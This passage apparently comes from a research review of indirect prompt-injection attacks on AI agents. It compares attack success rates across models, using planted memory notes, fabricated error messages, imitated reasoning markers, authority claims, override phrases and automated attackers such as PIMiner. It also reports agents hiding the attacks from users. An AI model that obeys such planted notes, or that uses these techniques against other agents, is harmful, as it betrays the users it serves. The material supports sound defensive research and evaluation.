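| Route of the command | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory when the task starts | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In a webpage or database result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| From a webpage to a second agent through memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

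DeepSeek would look completely safe in a test that used only planted memories and completely unsafe in one that used only tool results. This result held across three batches of runs over 17 days. But all the runs used one type of task at temperature 0, so they are closer to repeated measurements of a few cases than to a broad sample.

Wang suggests that DeepSeek treats stored memories as less trustworthy than fresh tool results. The last row of the table casts doubt on that explanation, because the second DeepSeek agent there also read the command from memory and followed it every time. The difference may come from how the memory was created, or from how the first agent worded it when summarising the page.

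In 40 runs with the two Claude models, the first agent never copied the command into memory, so the second agent received a summary without it. With GPT-5-mini as both agents, the command entered memory in three of 20 runs, and the second agent carried it out each time.

In Wang's pilot with PDF documents, the attack succeeded in two of three runs when GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku read it. Wang takes this as a sign that Claude filters commands when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. The first row of the earlier table is evidence against this, since Haiku read a planted memory in 20 runs and never acted on it. The scoring also counts any outgoing message that contains the code as a success, even one that quotes the command as a warning. Wang checked 22 successful attacks from the text experiments for such errors and found none, but those did not include the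 PDF runs.

The pilot suggests that a note's influence may depend on which model stored it. GPT-4o-mini followed the command in all three runs where DeepSeek had written the memory, but in none of the three where another GPT-4o-mini agent had written it from the same kind of document. Wang tentatively attributes this to DeepSeek copying the command word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like an order.

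### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Companies are already trying to plant lasting preferences in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The buttons appear only to request a summary of the page, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Ready-made software for making these buttons is freely available.

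These prompts are much more like the sentence about FareSearch than most of the injections in the web surveys, which searched mainly for attempts to override a model's instructions. Their placement is also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the link puts the text in the user's own message box and the assistant receives it as something the user typed. If the assistant stores the preference, it can later look like one the user expressed. Xu and colleagues found that a stored preference of that kind made three models choose a risky tool in nearly every trial.

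Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the preference or how many later answers changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. The prompts mostly promoted websites and companies as sources to cite or recommend. Microsoft did not test whether a preference planted this way would also affect an agent's choice of tools.

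## Which kinds of note are followed, and which are ignored?

Whether an agent follows a note could depend on the instruction in it, whether the agent can comply and still finish the user's task, the authority claimed in the note, and the kind of text it is written to resemble. An attacker can vary each of these, as in these versions of a note in the travel guide.

| Property | One version | Another version |
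|---|---|---|
| Demand | Search with FareSearch | Email the itinerary to an outside address |
| Compatibility with the task | Email the itinerary after finding a flight | Email the itinerary instead of finding a flight |
| Claimed authority | No stated author | A message from the travel office |
| Form | An ordinary sentence in the guide | An error message, or text that resembles the model's own reasoning |

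Experiments often change several of these properties at once. InjecAgent's stock phrase, an instruction to ignore previous instructions, sounds more forceful than a plain request. It also adds a demand to abandon the user's task, which is part of those previous instructions. If attacks with and without the phrase succeed at different rates, the cause could be the tone or the extra demand. The phrase roughly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) against InjecAgent's GPT-4 agent but weakened attacks on Jev.

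*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, separates the effect of an instruction's wording from the effect of what it demands, although it tests the user's own instructions and not planted notes. The researchers keep the system prompt and output format fixed and vary how much freedom the user gives the agent, in five steps from confirming first to buying the best match. Separately, they reword the instruction in 24 ways that keep its meaning and make eight edits to irrelevant details, such as the order of clauses. If the agent's decisions change across the 24 rewordings, the cause can't be a change in what the instruction demands.

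### Facts, preferences and instructions

Whether a model follows a note can depend heavily on what the note tells it to do. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 usually followed a README instruction to list files, but never one to delete a system file. Those instructions differ mainly in how harmful they are. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, instead compared types of content: false facts (the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon), preferences (always recommend Python), instruction overrides (share user information freely) and personas (talk like a pirate).

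Wang planted the text at the start of a conversation, added unrelated turns, and then asked questions designed to bring out the planted behaviour. A separate model judged whether each answer adopted it. The table gives the number of runs in which the model adopted the behaviour at the start and at the end, which was turn 20 for the first three models and turn 10 for Llama.

| Model | False fact | Preference | Instruction override | Persona |
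|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder-3B | 0/5 → 5/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 | 0/5 → 0/5 | 5/5 → 0/5 |
| Qwen2.5-coder-7B | 0/5 → 5/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 | 0/5 → 0/5 | 5/5 → 0/5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0/5 → 0/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 | 0/5 → 5/5 | 3/5 → 5/5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0/10 → 0/10 | 10/10 → 10/10 | 10/10 → 10/10 | 9/10 → 1/10 |

Only the planted preference took hold in every run on every model. Wang suggests that a model can check a false fact against what it already knows but has nothing to check a recommendation against. This explanation fits GPT-4o-mini and Llama better than the two Qwen models, which rejected the false fact at first but had adopted it by turn 20. Testing only immediately after planting would have missed the Qwen models' later adoption of the false fact and GPT-4o-mini's delayed adoption of the instruction override.

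The samples are small, and even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The study's planted texts also include only two preferences and two instruction overrides. The overrides are more harmful, so the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as type of content.

The surrounding task also affected how often planted content worked. In another experiment, Wang planted false facts, preferences and instruction overrides in equal numbers while GPT-4o-mini worked on three kinds of task. The model adopted the planted content in 89 of 90 runs on security analysis, 33 of 90 on looking up information, and 25 of 90 on recommending code. Wang guesses that security tasks make the model more likely to follow detailed instructions. The results pool the three types of content, so they don't show which type worked best in each task.

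The FareSearch note is a preference, so these results suggest that a model may accept it readily. But the results concern answers rather than tool calls. Wang's methods also include adding planted text to the system prompt, where it has far more authority than a line in a travel guide.

### Notes that leave room for the user's task

An agent has less reason to reject a note if it can comply and still do what the user asked. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested this with 949 AgentDojo pairings of a user task and an attacker's goal. They gave the same goals to four models in several wordings, then added a cue telling the agent to handle the attacker's request before returning to the user's task. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the cue.

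| Wording of the note | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain directive | 3.1% → 22.6% | 3.9% → 16.9% | 3.5% → 17.1% | 2.7% → 25.3% |
| Override phrase | 3.0% → 10.0% | 9.1% → 21.9% | 4.0% → 10.6% | 3.0% → 18.8% |
| Message in the user's name | 37.6% → 44.5% | 22.0% → 34.4% | 19.6% → 27.3% | 41.8% → 50.3% |
| Imitation of chat formatting | 17.1% → 32.5% | 32.1% → 37.5% | 17.5% → 27.5% | Not tested |

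The cue raised the attack success rate in all 15 comparisons, although the attacker's goals stayed the same. The increase was smaller for the message in the user's name than for the plain directive, possibly because that message already told the agent that it could do the user's task afterwards.

On every model except Llama, the override phrase on its own worked about as well as the plain directive, and with the cue it worked clearly worse. A note with both parts tells the model to disregard the user's task and then to resume it. This contradiction may be why the phrase interfered with the cue, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

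The cue changes more than compatibility. It is written in the first person, as though by the user, which adds a claim of authority, and it repeats the request and gives it priority. The experiment therefore shows that a short addition can make the same goal much more likely to succeed, but not that compatibility accounts for the whole increase.

In many runs, the agent didn't finish the user's task even though the note had told it to return to that task. Lee and colleagues measured this with their complete attack, which combines the cue with a claim that the note comes from the user. The attack reduced the share of user tasks completed from 90% to 35% for Qwen3-235B, from 51% to 36% for Llama, from 70% to 34% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 73% to 46% for Gemini. A note may therefore only need to appear compatible with the user's task for the agent to follow it.

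Returning to the user's task also makes an attack harder to notice, because the agent's final reply tends to describe the last thing it did. On Llama, the attack that imitated chat formatting succeeded in 32.1% of trials, but the reply concealed it in only 2.6%. With the cue to return to the user's task, the attack succeeded in 37.5% of trials and the reply concealed it in 26.3%. GPT-4o made these judgments from the replies.

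### Choosing an attack that fits the task

An attacker can also choose a goal that resembles what the user wants. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does this automatically. For instance, if the agent is arranging a coffee delivery, a request to transfer money fits the task better than a request to delete a file.

The attack needs to know which tool the agent called last, which the operator of a malicious tool server might see. From records of harmless runs, it estimates how likely tool j is to follow tool i:

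P(j | i) = number of times j followed i / number of times any tool followed i.

The attack takes the tool the model is most likely to call next and finds the attack tool closest to it in meaning. If the attack fails, a second part of the system uses the model's reasoning to work out why the model refused, then rewrites the note. The researchers tested the attack on IPI-3K, their own collection of 3,691 agent runs and 277 attack tools. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without any added defence.

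| Model | Override phrase | Combined attack | InjecAgent's attack | AutoHijacker | AdapTools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.4% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% | 29.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-8B | 39.4% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 47.4% | 69.3% |

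The combined attack joins several known techniques. AutoHijacker uses a language model to improve the attack text, and Wang and colleagues had to reimplement it because its code was not public.

Choosing a tool that fits accounts for less than half of AdapTools' lead over AutoHijacker. Without this step, AdapTools still succeeded in 21.4% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 52.7% on Qwen3-8B, and adding it raised those rates by 4.7 and 7.9 percentage points. Both increases are in the expected direction, but the researchers give no margins of error. Changing the tool also changes what the attacker gets and how dangerous the request looks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the tool's fit from the effect of what the attacker requests.

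The models' written reasoning offers a little more support. When Qwen3-8B refused an attack, it often described the request as a security risk or a distraction, and sometimes as unrelated to what the user wanted. A model has little basis for any of these objections when a note recommends searching for flights with FareSearch.

### Claims of authority

Liao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a note's stated source matters. They found that a statement shifted the answer nearly twice as far when they labeled it trusted as when they labeled it untrusted. An attacker usually can't add a genuine mark of trust, but can claim to be someone the agent should obey.

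Lee and colleagues tested the effect of claiming to be the user by removing parts of their full attack on Llama-3.3-70B. The full attack, which addressed the agent in the user's name, had a success rate of 32.5%. The rate fell to 21.9% without the opening that claimed to come from the user, and to 24.8% without the cue to return to the task. Both parts seem to contribute, but they overlap because the opening also mentions finishing the original task and the cue is also in the user's voice. The attacker has to know the user's name for the attack to work as designed.

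An authoritative tone isn't necessarily the most effective. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, an authoritative note succeeded in 60% of 20 trials and a neutral one in 25%, but notes with a helpful tone or an assumed persona did about as well as the authoritative one or better. The samples were too small to show whether any of these differences are real.

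Models can also treat a note as authoritative because of where it appears, even if it claims no authority. *VIGIL* (2026) argues that models treat tool definitions and feedback from running tools as binding constraints, so they can mistake a false error message for a system command. *VATS* (2026) tests a similar idea with an attacker who controls a codebase search tool. The tool returns a fabricated error containing instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent then tries to email workspace data to the attacker.

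In *VATS*, attacks through error messages succeeded three times as often as standard indirect injection across Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The apparent authority of an error message may be only one reason. An error also interrupts the user's task, so following the attacker's request can look like the way to resume it. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, even ordinary temporary errors led agents to switch to more powerful tools than they needed. The system prompt in *VATS* may also have helped the attack, because it gave no specific recovery rules and left the agent to use its best judgement after a failed call.

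The design of *VATS* allows a more precise test of claimed authority. One set of changes varies only the markers of authority, from none to moderate to high, while another rewords the message without changing any of the properties under study. Comparing the two would show whether claimed authority has an effect beyond that of rewording. The threefold increase can't show this, because it comes from comparing error messages as a whole with other injections.

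### Notes that resemble the model's own reasoning

Planted text can imitate the reasoning that many models write before they act, including the special markers around it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this technique, called thought injection.

In the first, the system prompt contained customer records and an instruction not to disclose them. The user's message included fabricated reasoning in favour of disclosure, with or without reasoning markers around it. The researchers ran 100 such prompts ten times each on three models.

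| Model | Leaked data, without markers | Leaked data, with markers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

The markers more than tripled the leak rate on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Since the rest of the text was the same, this is good evidence that the markers' effect depends on the model. However, the attack was in the user's own message, and the models had no tools to choose from.

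In the second experiment, an indirect injection, an agent had to summarise a business document that contained a planted note. The note was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which an outside machine could run commands or add a backdoor to code in a shared repository. To imitate a model's reasoning, the researchers copied what MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 had written when asked directly to do these tasks. They tried each text on both models and compared it with an ordinary set of instructions presented as a security exercise. Each percentage below comes from 50 runs, except those in the last column, which combine 100 runs with and without markers.

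| Target model and goal | Own reasoning, with markers | Own reasoning, no markers | Other model's reasoning, with markers | Other model's reasoning, no markers | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, connection | 42% | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, connection | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

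MiniMax was most vulnerable to its own reasoning but also followed some of GLM's. GLM followed its own reasoning only for the connection and almost never followed MiniMax's. A tester who used only one model's reasoning could therefore badly misjudge how vulnerable the other model was.

The evidence from Illendula and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a note's voice, rather than its instruction, determines whether the attack works. A note copied from the target's reasoning also contains the target's own plan for completing the task, which may be easier for that model to follow. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest combining different plans with different voices to separate the two effects. Their comparison of notes with and without markers avoids the problem because the plan stays the same, and on MiniMax the markers raised success about fivefold. Ye and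 colleagues provide better evidence on style itself, since rewriting the same forged arguments in ordinary prose greatly weakened their attack in tests with harmful chat requests.

The form of a note also affected whether the agent warned the user about it. When GLM-5.2 read a connection note in MiniMax's style, the attack never succeeded, but the agent's final reply omitted the note in 92% of runs with markers and 22% without them. With the ordinary instructions, each model omitted the note in at most 18% of runs under every condition.

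## How much do current models differ?

In coding tests by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 followed none of the planted instructions it read, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67% of them. Other tests show smaller gaps, and some rank models from the same companies in a different order. The scores often differ because the tests count different things.

### Reading a score

An attack success rate (ASR) that counts every run depends on both how often the agent reads the note and how often it then follows it. A model that reads half the notes and follows 40% of those has an ASR of 20%, the same as a model that reads every note and follows 20% of them. If a new harness showed every note to both models, the first model's ASR would rise to 40% and the second's would stay at 20%.

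The tests below ask for harmful actions, so their scores hardly need correcting for what the agent would have done without the note.

A score of 0% means little without the number of trials. If a note works with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n failures:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

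If no planted note changes a model's tool choice during testing, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 14% for 20 trials, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. This bound assumes that the trials are independent and that future notes resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't apply to better-written notes.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the single-attempt success rate and k is the number of attempts. That would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The attacks evidently succeeded early in some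 cases and failed all 100 times in others, so a single-attempt score can't be reliably converted into a score for many attempts.

### Eight agents, one fixed text

Guo and colleagues tested eight agents with the same planted text, a standard template that is written as a message from the user and puts the attacker's task first. The table gives the conditional ASR, averaged over attacker goals and over places such as files, webpages and messages, but not tool descriptions.

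| Model | Tool use | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

All eight agents ran in the same harness, AgentDojo's own, only for the tool-use tasks, and six of them scored between 0% and 0.3% there, too close to tell apart. In the coding and office tasks, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's agent software and the others in OpenAI's. The large differences among GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Grok and Gemini therefore appeared within a single harness. The Claude models' lead over GPT-5.4 may be partly due to the different software, and their differences from GPT-5.6 are too small to interpret.

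Testing a model on a single set of tasks can be misleading. GPT-5-mini did as well as Claude Opus 5 on the tool-use tests, but it followed more than a fifth of the notes it read in the office tasks.

Each figure also depends on the mix of attacker goals. If more of the goals had looked harmless, such as listing files, GPT-5.4 would have scored higher than 12.2% in coding.

In 18% of the failed attacks on GPT-4o in the tool-use tasks, the model tried to follow the note's instructions but didn't succeed. If that proportion holds for the runs in the table, GPT-4o acted on about 54% of the notes it read, compared with the 43.6% counted as successful attacks. GPT-5.4 had no such failed attempts.

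The template's wording may also have affected the comparison. The printed version addresses the model as GPT-4. If all eight agents received that version, the wrong name could have made the message less convincing to most of them.

### A trained attacker

GPT-5.4's near-zero score in the tool-use tasks rose under a better attack. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write planted text and choose where to put it, rewarding it for successful attacks on GPT-4o. They then used it against GPT-5.4 without further training.

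The trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of attempts on 30 test cases with attacker goals it had not trained on. Three standard templates never succeeded, even when the researchers put them in the places the trained attacker had chosen. GPT-5.4 read the planted text in every case, so the difference came from the wording. It also completed 88.9% of the user's tasks, the same rate as without an attack, which would make the attack harder to notice.

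With only 30 cases, these figures are imprecise. A 33.3% result is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 51%, and a zero result with a true rate of up to 10%. But these ranges don't overlap, so the trained attacker was almost certainly better than the templates.

The trained attacker also narrowed the apparent gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. On the same kind of cases, the best-placed template had succeeded 34.7% of the time against GPT-4o and never against GPT-5.4, while the trained attacker succeeded 59.1% and 33.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues tested this transfer only on GPT-5.4, so the near-zero scores for GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 models still reflect only one fixed text.

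### The 2026 public competition

A public competition can test models against a much wider range of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a graphical interface.

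Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was already working for a user. They wrote text for one slot in the outside content, such as the body of an email, and watched how the model responded. They knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

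The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work. An agent sorting emails might be told to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. This is closer to the FareSearch note than an order to send data to a stranger would be, but the actions were always clearly against the user's interests.

The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.3%. These rates are low partly because the denominator includes every attempt, even the exploratory ones that participants never submitted for judging. Counting scenarios gives a less comfortable picture. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The final figures leave out four scenarios from a trial round.)

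The concealment requirement also widens the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions for the final reply. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions met them, which, given its published score, implies that it performed the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The gap is about eightfold for actions alone, compared with seventeenfold in the published scores.

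Test conditions varied between models. Three couldn't process images and skipped the graphical scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst result (16.2%, compared with 8.9% with ordinary tools). Ten models ran with reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Participants could also choose where to focus their attacks, although they saw the models only under random names and most models attracted a similar number of attackers.

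Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. This raised the scores considerably because it removed most of the weak attempts.

| Model | All competition attempts | Successful attacks, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but in the rerun Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, had a rate of 16%.

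The collection of attacks probably makes the strongest models look more robust than they are. It included up to nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario, so most were attacks on models that broke easily, and only 44 were attacks on Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A collection with more attacks as strong as those that broke Opus 4.5 would succeed more often against nearly every model.

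### Automated attackers

Attack programs can try many versions of a note and use the failures to improve the next one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested several such programs on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The best attack had a success rate of 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 4.7% against GPT-5.

The figure for GPT-5 is an average over repeated runs. Across four independent attempts to develop the attack, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairings. Another version of the attack had almost the same ASR, 4.5%, but succeeded on only about 14% of the pairings. It worked more reliably on those pairings, which the ASR alone doesn't show.

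Attack success depended as much on which model wrote the attacks as on which model was targeted. When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, the best version succeeded in 4.7% of attempts against GPT-5, but when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the rate was 0.4%. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with GPT-5-mini's attacks would have underestimated the success rate by more than a factor of ten.

Some attacks also failed to carry over between models. Strings of mostly meaningless tokens, optimised on Qwen3-4B, worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained on GPT-4o wrote readable text, and its attacks carried over to GPT-5.4. Weak transfer of one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from attacks developed on other models.

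*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, a more recent attacker that was far more successful. PIMiner keeps a library of strategies from earlier attacks. For each new case, it picks the most relevant strategies, writes a note, and revises the note after each failure, for up to ten attempts. The researchers tested it on 21 scenarios from the public competition and 30 cases from AgentDojo. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

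| Target | Competition scenarios | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% (16 of 21) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% (13 of 21) | 53.3% (16 of 30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% (9 of 21) | 40.0% (12 of 30) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% (1 of 21) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |

PIMiner had practised on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with other cases, but not on the other three models, which may have raised its success rate on Sonnet. Opus 4.5 still stands out for its low success rate, although one success in 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21%.

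Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition's rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see more than a real attacker usually can. That bound holds only for attackers of similar skill. PIMiner's first attempt succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of the competition scenarios, compared with the competition's average of 1.0% per attempt. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because their average includes beginners and half-finished ideas, but that average doesn't represent a determined attacker either.

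The strength of the attack also determines whether a test reveals differences between models. Wang and colleagues compared attacks on three small OpenAI models using InjecAgent cases. PAIR and TAP start over on each case and use a language model to revise the attack, while RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker on many cases.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
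| Plain instruction | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 24% | 32% | 1% |
| TAP | 40% | 54% | 8% |
| RL-Hammer | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PISmith | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PIMiner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Although the rows are not strictly comparable, GPT-5-nano looks much safer than the other two models only against PAIR and TAP, which are attacks of medium strength. All three models look safe with the plain instruction, and all three fail almost every time against the strongest attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the last three rows allow ten attempts per case and the figures for the older attacks come from an earlier paper.

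### Six scores for one model

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in several of these tests, and its scores range from 0.5% to 63%.

| Test | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Each attempt separately | 0.5% |
| Successful competition attacks, rerun | One per attack | 2.5% |
| PIMiner on competition scenarios | Up to 10 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
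| The same benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| The same benchmark | 100 | 63% |

These figures are all correct, but they are not interchangeable. Comparing the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 with PIMiner's 61.9% for GPT-5.1 would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models. On the competition scenarios with PIMiner, the rates are 4.8% for Opus 4.5 and 61.9% for GPT-5.1, which is still a large difference.

### Figures from developers

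Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which compares models on a Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark reportedly contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces (The Space Lab, *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

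| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

For a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The comparison dates from July 2026, so it excludes models released since.

These results show a much larger gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than the fixed template did. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 followed between 0% and 0.6% of the notes it read, slightly fewer than Opus 5 in the office tasks. In the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to fail. Both results can be true because a model can reliably ignore one familiar template and still fail against one of 15 more varied attacks. A developer choosing between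 the two models would learn more from the harder test, though the company that published it also made the model that did best.

Anthropic's cards also give results by type of task. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and for Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards in the last column are extra protections outside the model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
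|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with reasoning | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with reasoning | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with reasoning | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The increase in the coding rows from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 could reflect differences between the tests rather than the newer model being easier to attack. The Opus 4.8 test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the target, while the Opus 4.6 result comes from a deliberately restricted environment.

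To test browsing, Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from the model's training. The browser test of Opus 5 also had 129 scenarios. The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with reasoning on and no added safeguards. With safeguards that scan what the model reads and review risky actions, no attack succeeded.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this result as a possible solution. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, zero successes would still be consistent with attacks working in up to 2.3% of them. The zero was also measured on the whole system, including its safeguards. A company that uses Opus 5 in its own software without those safeguards should expect a rate nearer to the 3.70%, or higher if its attackers are better.

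The newest models seem to continue the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

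Those two models also suggest that refusing harmful user requests and ignoring planted instructions are different skills, so a developer shouldn't use refusal rates as a substitute for injection tests. In computer-use tests, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful requests from users, more than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, but it was the easiest of the three to hijack on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, but it resisted planted instructions at least as well as Opus 5.

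## Why do some models resist while others follow?

A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) for several reasons. Its developer may have trained it to ignore planted instructions, or it may be capable enough to recognise that a tool is wrong for the task. It may rarely read the notes, or it may reason about them before it acts. It may behave more carefully because it suspects it is being tested. Experiments can at least partly test each of these explanations.

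| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training against planted instructions | The same model resists more after the training, especially against attacks like those it trained on |
| Greater capability | Stronger models resist more, whatever the attack |
| Fewer notes read | Differences between models shrink when only runs in which the agent read the note count |
| Reasoning before acting | The same model resists more with reasoning switched on |
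| Suspicion of a test | The same model resists less when it believes the situation is real |

### Instruction-hierarchy training

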